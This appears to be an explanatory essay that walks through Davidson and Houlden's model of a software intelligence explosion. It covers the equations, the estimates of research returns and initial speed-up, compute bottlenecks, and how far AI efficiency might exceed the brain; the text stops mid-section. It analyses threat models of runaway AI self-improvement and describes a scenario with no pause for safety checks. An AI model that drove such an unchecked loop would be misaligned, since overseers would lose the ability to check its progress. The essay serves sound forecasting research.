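# Estimating AI takeoff from sparse data: how far AI efficiency might exceed the human brain

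## What a takeoff model computes and what it needs to know

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve once AI systems do a substantial part of AI research. In the model, research produces better AI, better AI does more research, and this loop either speeds up or slows down. Nobody has yet observed such a loop from start to finish, so modellers borrow equations from the economics of innovation and put numbers into them to project the rate of improvement.

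Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled one form of the loop, the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware stays fixed. They estimate a probability of about 60% that it would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress ten or more. The computed figures are 57% and 18%, but they warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. For compressing the same amounts of progress into four months, the figures are 41% and 12%.

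A "year of progress" here means the combined improvement from better software and more hardware in a typical recent year. Three such years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The percentages apply only if AI has already taken over all of the research inside an AI company, nobody pauses the work to understand it or check its safety, and more effective computation keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. The 60% chance of that much progress in a year therefore doesn't account for the possibility that these conditions won't hold.

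In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky used evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an intelligence explosion that might last years or seconds. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy simulated software, hardware and spending together. In its median run, AI took about three years to go from being able to readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson and Houlden instead start from full automation of AI research and leave out hardware and spending, which lets them model software in more detail.

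The calculation that produces the 60% and the 20% is short enough to follow by hand once a few terms are defined.

### The quantities

Davidson and Houlden use "software" to mean every source of AI progress other than additional computation: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, programs that let a model use tools, and methods that let it reason for longer before it answers. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and they often measure software by the computation it saves. Training efficiency is high when it takes few FLOP to train a system to a given level of ability, and runtime efficiency is high when the trained system needs few FLOP to do a given piece of work. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software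 might do as much as ten used with 2020 software. Because the gains are very large, researchers count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so six OOMs is a factor of a million.

The simulation starts on the day that an AI company deploys ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can fully automate AI research. By Davidson and Houlden's definition, ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises the cognitive labour going into research 900-fold. They also discuss definitions that range from a tenfold increase to a 100,000-fold one. The choice matters because the simulated explosion starts slowly under a weak definition, while much of the explosion happens before the simulation begins under a strong one.

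The starting point is some way off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calculated the loop's current strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measuring AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-unit rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising. The inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model therefore describe a situation that nobody has been able to measure directly.

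### The law of motion

Three equations carry the model. Economists use the first to describe how technology grows when new ideas become harder to find:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of AI software and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves. R is the total input to research, which combines cognitive labour, L, with the computation available for experiments, C. C stays constant. In the third equation, L is proportional to S because AI does all the research, so better software increases the input to further research. The constants a, b, c and d only set the scale.

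The model's results depend on three parameters. Lambda (λ) accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once and get in one another's way. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.6, doubling the research input raises the rate of progress by about half. Beta (β) measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Davidson and Houlden set alpha (α), the weight of labour relative to computation in research, at one half.

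Substituting the second and third equations into the first shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). Better software supplies more labour, which adds λα to the exponent, while easy discoveries run out, which subtracts β. Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λα is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. Davidson and Houlden define two quantities that are easier to match with evidence. The returns to parallel labour, p, equal λα: if the amount of labour doubles overnight, p is the number of times that the pace of progress doubles. The returns to research, r, equal λα/β: if cumulative research effort doubles, r is the number of times that software doubles. Cumulative effort builds up over time, so doubling the workforce does not immediately double the technology. Two hundred people working for a year contribute twice as much effort as one hundred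 people working for the same time.

With these definitions the model shrinks to one line:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling of software takes as long as the last. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of software, and hence of the AI workforce, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling of effort produces less than one doubling of software, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

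With p at its central value of 0.3, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before if r is 0.6, 0.97 times as long if r is 1.2, and 0.89 times as long if r is 2.4. These small differences compound over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement in software. If r stays constant, the doubling time at the end is four times what it was at the start in the first case, about 0.7 times in the second and 0.3 times in the third. Davidson and Houlden's median value for r is 1.2, which is close to the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. If the estimate were only a little lower, their median run would slow down from the start.

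If r stays above 1 in the recursion, the doubling times shrink so fast that software becomes infinitely efficient by a definite date. To avoid this implausible result, Davidson and Houlden add an effective limit, an assumed ceiling on software efficiency. They also reduce r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, choosing the amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

The limit therefore affects progress long before software reaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 once software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the limit, and progress slows from then on. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, acceleration stops after a little under 2 OOMs. If the limit were twice as far away, acceleration would continue for twice as many OOMs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) hold r constant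 instead. With r between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. In Davidson and Houlden's model, starting at 1.2 produces a much milder acceleration, because the limit reduces r from the first doubling.

### Four inputs

Running the recursion requires a first doubling time, a starting value of r, a value of p, and the number of doublings left before the ceiling. The first doubling time is the recent doubling time of software divided by an initial speed-up, the factor by which progress accelerates when ASARA is deployed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has lately been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about eleven days.

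| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Some of these ranges are better supported than others. The range for r is based on measurements of past progress in computer vision, followed by a series of adjustments. The range for the speed-up relies on small surveys of AI researchers and on the model's own equations. The range for the distance to the limit comes from a comparison between AI training and human learning, extended by guesses about how far human learning itself falls short of the best possible. Davidson and Houlden say that they know of no good evidence on λ, one of the two components of p. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the four ranges into probabilities by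 running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges and counting the outcomes.

The two headline results depend on the four inputs to different degrees. Because the simulation holds hardware fixed and software accounted for only half of recent progress, three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up sustained for a year would be enough, and the median speed-up is eight. The 60% estimate can therefore be reasonable even if progress is unlikely to accelerate much, provided that it does not slow quickly. Ten years of overall progress require an average speed-up of twenty over the year, and most of the assumed range is too low to reach that without further acceleration. The limit must also be at least ten OOMs away, or the ten-year outcome is impossible whatever the other inputs are. So the 20% estimate depends heavily on the distance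 to the limit, which has the weakest evidence of the four inputs and which Davidson and Houlden describe as especially uncertain.

### Whether the units agree

Three figures link the simulation to calendar time: effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, software has accounted for half of AI progress, and software has been doubling every three months. These figures look inconsistent. Doubling every three months is a sixteenfold gain in a year, which is more than the tenfold growth from software and hardware combined. If software accounts for half of that tenfold growth, and the two halves multiply, software improves by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or doubles every seven months.

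Most of the discrepancy comes from a change of unit. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months, which is close to the seven-month figure, to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because the simulation measures software in units of labour, where software has "doubled" when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Doubling training efficiency does more than that, since the developer can use the saving to train a more capable system. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

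A smaller mismatch remains. If software doubles training efficiency twice a year and hardware contributes as much again, effective compute doubles four times a year and grows sixteenfold, but the trend they cite is tenfold. They use the tenfold figure to convert 6 to 16 OOMs into 6 to 16 years of progress, then use four doublings a year to convert those years into doublings for the simulation. This turns a limit of 16 OOMs into one of just over 19. (This assumes the four are doublings of effective compute, each worth two doublings of labour. If they were doublings of labour, the farthest limit would allow only 64 of them, fewer than the 80 needed for ten years of progress, so the published 18% could not arise.) The extra fifth of headroom matters, but it is small compared with the range of limits, which spans ten OOMs.

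The factor of 2 is more troubling because it rests on toy experiments and an analogy with human workers, and it enters the model twice. It shortens the recent doubling time from six months to three and doubles the estimate of r early in the adjustments. If Davidson and Houlden had chosen 1.7, both inputs would have been less favourable to an explosion.

### Outside the range of observation

Interpolation means estimating a value between measured points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Someone who knows how efficient AI training was in 2020 and 2024 can interpolate a figure for 2022 with little risk, because almost any reasonable curve through those two points will pass close to the true 2022 value. After 2024 the curves diverge, and the data no longer help to choose among them.

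Davidson and Houlden's model extrapolates in several directions at once. In the model, ASARA instantly multiplies the research workforce by 900, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, as Chan and colleagues note. The model also holds computation constant, but every measurement of software progress comes from years when computation was growing rapidly.

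The gap is widest for efficiency gains. The largest historical improvement that Davidson and Houlden cite is a reduction of 2 OOMs over three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues give a longer record for the same system, in which the requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a little under 3 OOMs. The simulation assumes room for at least 6 OOMs of gains and allows up to 16. The comparison is imperfect because the historical figures describe reaching a fixed level of ability with less computation, while Davidson and Houlden have in mind reaching higher levels with the same computation. This difference makes the record a less direct guide to the ceiling and hardly strengthens the case for such large gains. Davidson and Houlden themselves give the lack of any precedent for such gains as a reason to be sceptical of their range.

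Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know the law that governs the motion and have tested it to great precision. In a takeoff model, the law is itself an assumption. The model therefore has structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether its equations are right. The four ranges cover only uncertainty about which numbers to put into those equations. Running the same equations ten thousand times with different numbers does not reduce the structural uncertainty.

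The second of the three equations above rests on the assumption that more labour always helps, however scarce computation is. With α at one half, doubling the labour raises the research input by 41% whether the company has a million chips or ten. If labour cannot replace experiments, a 900-fold increase in labour may achieve little, and no value of r or p in these equations reproduces the way such a bottleneck tightens over time. Davidson and Houlden flag the assumption as important. A second assumption is that the rate of progress is a power of the present level of technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that economists use powers because they are convenient and flexible, and that other formulas are possible. If the rate were proportional to the level multiplied by its own logarithm, progress would eventually outpace every exponential curve but never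 reach infinity at a definite date.

A rival model shows how much can depend on such choices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring software on a single scale. On that scale, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so a large enough crowd of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Davidson and Houlden's labour units, which convert gains in capability into extra copies, have the same consequence. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, the work it does per unit of computation on those tasks. An explosion then requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. His central estimates of the two returns,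 which correspond to r, are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is only just above the threshold of 1.

In Tadepalli's simulation, an explosion occurs in 49% of draws. As the nearest equivalent, Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after ASARA arrives. The similarity between the two figures is weak confirmation because Tadepalli's condition concerns gradual automation that never quite becomes complete, and his equations contain no ceiling. His model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, so he says it can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion.

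## How research returns and the initial speed-up are estimated

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of doing this. They start from the same kind of equation as Davidson and Houlden:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, I is the input to research, θ sets the scale, and β and λ keep the meanings they had above. Suppose that A has been growing by a steady percentage each year, and I by another steady percentage. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, which means that the growing difficulty of discovery exactly cancels the growing research effort. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. Dividing gives

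r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

The earlier definition of r used cumulative research effort, but using annual effort makes no difference here, because the running total of an exponentially growing quantity ends up growing at the same percentage rate. Estimating r therefore requires only two average growth rates. In the United States from 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which puts r at about 0.27. This means research effort had to double between three and four times for productivity to double once.

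When productivity and research input both grow exponentially, the data contain almost no information about λ and β separately. The American figures cover 67 years, but the two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that Erdil and colleagues count them as worth about three independent observations for distinguishing λ from β. This helps to explain why Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on λ. When Erdil and colleagues fit the equation to these figures, they cannot even reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Estimating r from these figures therefore requires other grounds for believing that research drives productivity.

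### What the series contain

Software has better returns than the American economy as a whole, but the records are shorter and mostly much thinner.

| Domain | Evidence on output | Measure of research input | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Frequent measurements, 2013–2024 | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Image recognition | One average growth rate, 2012–2022 | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile 0.8 to 2.4) |
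| Reinforcement learning | One average growth rate | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | One average growth rate | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | One average growth rate | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |
| US economy | 66 year-to-year changes, 1948–2014 | Estimated number of researchers | 0.25 (standard error 0.06, if λ is positive) |

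The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Whenever its developers adopt a change, they estimate how much it raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into computation saved, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the same work, gives r as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. Even eleven years of frequent measurements are therefore not enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

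For image recognition, the only evidence on output is that training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Estimating r from this one number requires Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. The median estimate of 1.4 corresponds to a research community that doubled roughly once a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper from the group that published Davidson and Houlden's model, gives the 5th and 95th percentiles. It warns that the true uncertainty is wider, since a count of authors may be the wrong measure of effort. A single data point also can't be used to test how well the equation describes the history of the field.

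Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition estimate, which they call the best-quality data on the question. Epoch AI, which produced that estimate, puts more weight on chess, where it has the best data. Both choices are defensible, because training an image classifier resembles frontier AI research more than tuning a chess engine does, while the chess data can be used to test whether the equation fits. But the image-recognition estimate is 1.4 and the chess estimate is 0.83, which puts them on opposite sides of 1. If Davidson and Houlden had applied the same adjustments to the chess estimate, they would have finished at about 0.7 instead of 1.2.

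Data on language models would be the most relevant. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for language models using the number of published papers on natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate is higher than those for image recognition and reinforcement learning, and they report that its entire 90% interval is above 1. The evidence on output is again a single average growth rate, so they have to assume that the rate of progress was constant. They consider this assumption weakly supported, and suggest that progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

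### From 1.4 to 1.2

The figure of 1.4 is for human researchers improving the training of image classifiers while computing power grew. Davidson and Houlden need a figure for AI systems improving AI in general on a fixed stock of chips, so they adjust the 1.4 five times. The last column below shows what the final figure would have been if they had left out only one of these adjustments.

| Adjustment | Factor | r after this step | Final r without this step |
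|---|---|---|---|
| Better training also buys capability | × 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Gains made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | × 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first factor converts training efficiency to copies of the AI, the same conversion that halved the recent doubling time of software, and it raises r more than any other step. Without it, the final value of r would be 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. With a median of 0.6 and the same threefold margin on either side, the chance that progress accelerates at all would fall from nearly 60% to a little over a quarter. Replacing the factor of 2 with 1.7, the lower of the two estimates behind it, would reduce the final value to 1.02, too close to the threshold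 to produce any noticeable acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden also test the case where software progress consists only of running the same AI with less compute. They first reduce their estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and storing numbers at lower precision. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But they don't apply the three downward adjustments used in their main estimate, which in full would give a range of about 0.3 to 0.6. The test is therefore weaker evidence for an r above 1 than it seems, although the full adjustments may be too large, since reducing the compute needed to run a model depends less on large experiments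 than training a better one does.

Davidson and Houlden cite no measurement for the second factor, 1.45. They reason that fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve AI on top of better training, that some of these methods let it think faster, and that the gains may run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind often had the same effect in particular domains as five times as much training computation, and occasionally a hundred times as much. Because r compares growth rates, estimating it would require knowing how often such gains arrive and how fast the effort spent on finding them has grown, as well as how large each gain is.

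The third factor also rests on an argument. Computing power no longer grows in the simulation, so researchers cannot keep increasing the number of experiments they run each year, which should lower the returns to their labour. Davidson and Houlden reduce the returns by only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number that laboratories can do each year has never risen much.

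The fourth step, which adjusts for fixed hardware, is based on measurements. Researchers with ever more hardware may have picked the easy improvements at each new scale, which they could not do on fixed hardware. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI study that tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition. That requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's estimate is a doubling every nine months, which gives the factor of 9/16. However, the two studies cover different years and use different methods, and their ratio reflects these differences too. Forethought reports that the same OpenAI study found doubling times of four to six months for language translation, four months for the game of Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. Those analyses were rougher and covered shorter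 periods, but they also held performance fixed, and all of them showed faster progress than Epoch's estimate.

The last step depends on the assumption that r declines towards a limit. If r falls by a tenth of its value with each OOM, and software gains about three more OOMs by 2030, r falls by 30% before ASARA arrives. A variant of the model simulates the years before ASARA, so it doesn't need this reduction. Davidson and Houlden therefore start the variant with r at 1.7 and move the limit three OOMs further away. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one then rises from 17% to 32%.

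Together, the upward steps multiply r by 2.9 and the downward steps divide it by 3.4. The final value is close to the original measurement of 1.4 only because these two large corrections nearly cancel. If all five factors were off by a quarter in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of three. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, allows for an error of about that size, but not for any additional error in the original measurement.

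### Labour and computation grew together

Dividing the growth of software by the growth of the workforce gives researchers the credit for everything that happened while their numbers rose, including whatever extra computing power contributed. Davidson and Houlden's equations show how large the error could be. If labour and computation count equally in research, then

growth of software ÷ growth of labour = r × (1 + growth of computation ÷ growth of labour)

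The historical method measures the left-hand side, which equals r only if computation did not grow. If computation grew as fast as the workforce, the method gives twice the true value, and if computation grew faster, the error is larger. By this formula, lowering the estimate from 4 to 3 would be right if the computation that matters for experiments had grown only a third as fast as labour.

Ho and Whitfill use input figures from one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models improved about threefold a year. They weight the two inputs by how much OpenAI spends on each. Its 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computation, so computation's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if one counts only research staff, adds their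 equity and includes a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use 67%. Weighting by spending is valid if markets are competitive, which may not be true of an industry with a few large buyers of chips and scarce talent.

The same growth rates give very different values of r, depending on the weights given to labour and computation. If staff get all the credit, r is about 1.3. If labour and computation have equal weights, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, r is about 0.5, and with Ho and Whitfill's weights it is about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill conclude that holding computation fixed should cut all their estimates by a factor of three, which puts them all below 1, including the high one for language models.

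These lower figures leave out the conversion into capability and the gains made after training, so they do not refute Davidson and Houlden. Multiplying by the factor of 2.9 for those two steps raises 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.5, so r could again be below or above the threshold of 1. The two hardware corrections are similar. Davidson and Houlden's two hardware steps divide r by about 2.4, and the formula above, with OpenAI's growth rates, divides it by 2.5. Davidson and Houlden's total correction could therefore be about right even if the evidence for each step is poor. Their r stays above 1 because of the two upward adjustments, which Ho and Whitfill do not make. Ho and Whitfill mention that greater intelligence could be worth much more in research than greater numbers, but they find very little data on the question.

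Even the count of researchers is only a proxy for research effort, which nobody has measured. OpenAI's staff list leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. A count of papers on language leaves out work on vision, even though today's language models use residual connections, which pass information past a layer of the network and owe much to vision research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that these omissions bias r downwards, because staff and computation probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a broader count would show slower growth in effort. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem for any young field, where a narrow count often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Headcounts also count the newest recruit the same as the average researcher. For the American economy, the number of researchers is estimated even less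 directly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

Another question is whether labour can replace computation when only one of them grows. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how readily a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output. Davidson and Houlden's equations set σ to exactly 1.

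Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimates of σ for frontier AI research, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computation are strong substitutes. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computation that frontier experiments need, σ is close to zero and the two are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu caution that the data are limited, particularly on research computation and wages. The models differ over which experiments are useful. If experiments of any size are useful, better software reduces the computation each one needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. But if researchers learn something new only from experiments near the size of the largest training runs, better software produces more capable models that take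 as much computation to train as before, and the number of useful experiments doesn't grow.

Forethought argues that useful experiments may need little computation. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, and automated researchers might design experiments better, catch errors before running them and stop runs as soon as the result is clear. History offers some support, since the ratio of chips to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting progress. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments at frontier scale, which has changed much less. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, as one would expect if new chips made new algorithms possible. If σ is close to zero, Ho and Whitfill explain, research grows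 only as fast as computation, whatever the value of r, so the loop cannot sustain an explosion on fixed hardware.

### Disagreement about past progress

Since r is a ratio of growth rates, an error in the estimated rate of software progress directly affects it. Older work on language models found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Later estimates are much higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, arrived at 16-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's central estimate and the researcher's entire range are above the older interval. Estimates based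 on long records can disagree too. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is only about 2.5-fold a year.

Putting these rates into Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives the following values.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if computation grows with labour | r if computation is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
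| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The bottom of Epoch's range is a gain of 1, which means no progress, so r is zero. At the top, r exceeds 1 even with computation fixed and no allowance for capability. Uncertainty about this growth rate alone therefore spans nearly all of Davidson and Houlden's range for r.

Estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ partly because they measure different things. Some track the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, and others track the cost of running one. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running language models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, a tenfold gain each year, but part of that gain came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency,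 midway between an estimate it considers too cautious and one it considers too generous. Rates of improvement also vary by domain. In a study of algorithms in general, about a quarter of the families examined doubled their efficiency in under a year on problems with large datasets, while close to half barely improved over several decades.

### The initial speed-up

There is a historical record for estimating r, but none for the initial speed-up, because no laboratory has ever replaced its researchers with AI. The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly what AI researchers expect, supplemented by calculations from the model's equations.

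In the most direct survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five researchers estimated how much ASARA, defined as in the model, would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Because software accounts for only half of recent progress, Davidson and Houlden double this to a tenfold speed-up of software. The researchers also estimated the gains from each source separately, such as fewer bugs or better use of small experiments. Multiplied together, these estimates came to 14 times, or 28 for software, almost three times the direct estimate. The researchers may have overlooked some gains at first, or the sources may overlap so that multiplying them counts some gains twice, but five respondents are too few to tell.

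A second line of evidence comes from the work behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. In a survey for that work, AI researchers said they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computation. *AI 2027* combines this answer with some further assumptions to derive a 21-fold speed-up. The formula Davidson and Houlden use to calculate the speed-up implies that progress would slow by 68%, which suggests that the researchers see computation as less of a bottleneck than Davidson and Houlden do. *AI 2027* also adds up specific gains from abundant labour, allowing for the limits of computation. This gives a speed-up of 5 for a "superhuman coder", which may be slightly weaker than ASARA, and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which is stronger. The system Davidson and Houlden have in mind lies between the two, probably nearer the lower end, but the estimates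 differ by a factor of about 80, so they don't narrow down its speed-up much.

Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives a speed-up of 15. Thirty times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold, because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Making each of them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold, because faster thinking doesn't add to that problem. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour had come from extra researchers working at normal speed, the same exponents would give a speed-up of just under 8. The estimate therefore depends on how the definition of ASARA divides the increase between speed and numbers, as well as on the total amount of labour.

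All of this depends on how easily labour can substitute for computation. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula in which the two are mild complements, with σ a little above 0.8. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, almost exactly the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Giving the two inputs equal weights reproduces that ceiling. With those weights, ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour raises the research input about tenfold, compared with 30-fold when σ is 1. If σ were one half, the same increase would not quite double the research input. If σ were near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, it would achieve almost nothing. The lowest speed-up the simulation allows is 2, so it excludes the case where a shortage of computation cancels most of the benefit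 of automation.

Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, below all these central estimates except the 5 for the superhuman coder. They say they are erring on the conservative side because weaker AI will have accelerated research before ASARA arrives. If ASARA could speed up software progress 30-fold, its predecessors might already have managed tenfold and used up the easier discoveries. Correcting downward is sensible, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much. The size of the correction matters because doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole simulated explosion run twice as fast.

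The evidence from 2026 concerns those predecessors. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% more research productivity per index point applies to laboratories where people still direct the research. Using it for ASARA means extrapolating from researchers with AI assistants to a laboratory without human researchers, where the tasks those assistants could not do no longer hold up the work. A large gain before ASARA also would not simply add to the eightfold median. Davidson and Houlden measure the speed-up against the pace of 2020 to 2024, so the eightfold figure already includes any acceleration since then, and ASARA can no longer make the discoveries that this acceleration brought forward.

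## Measuring AI against the brain: how large the present gap is

Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point for estimating the distance to the effective limit. The gap between AI training and human learning accounts for 2 to 6 of the 6 to 16 OOMs in their range. This part of the estimate has more evidence behind it than the guess about how far AI efficiency could exceed the brain's, but nobody has measured either of the quantities it compares: the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up and learn a profession, and the computation needed to train an AI that doesn't exist yet.

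### Three kinds of efficiency

People who call the brain efficient may mean that it uses little energy per operation, that it needs few operations to do a task, or that it needs little computation or data to learn the task. A machine can be better than the brain in one of these ways and worse in another. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that someone multiplying two long numbers in their head uses a vast number of nerve impulses on a job that takes a computer one FLOP. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that a 2015 speech-recognition program transcribed speech about as accurately as people do while using 1e9 (a one followed by nine zeros) FLOP per second. If the whole brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second and devotes at least a thousandth of that to the same task, the program needs at most a thousandth of the computation the brain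 uses for it.

How efficiently a system runs is weak evidence of how efficiently it learned. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report uses about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took a billion times as much.

| Comparison | Human brain | AI | Which needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 5e13 FLOP per joule | 1e13 FLOP per joule (chips of 2025) | Brain, by a factor of 5 |
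| Computation for one second of expert work | 1e15 FLOP | 1e15 FLOP (assumed for ASARA) | Equal by assumption |
| Computation to learn | 1e24 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP (assumed for ASARA) | Brain, by 4 OOMs |
| Words needed to learn language | Under 1e8 | 1e11 to 1e12 | Brain, by 3 to 4 OOMs |

The brain's figures in the top three rows all depend on the estimate that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does.

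### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report. He uses four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He doesn't claim that the brain itself does arithmetic.

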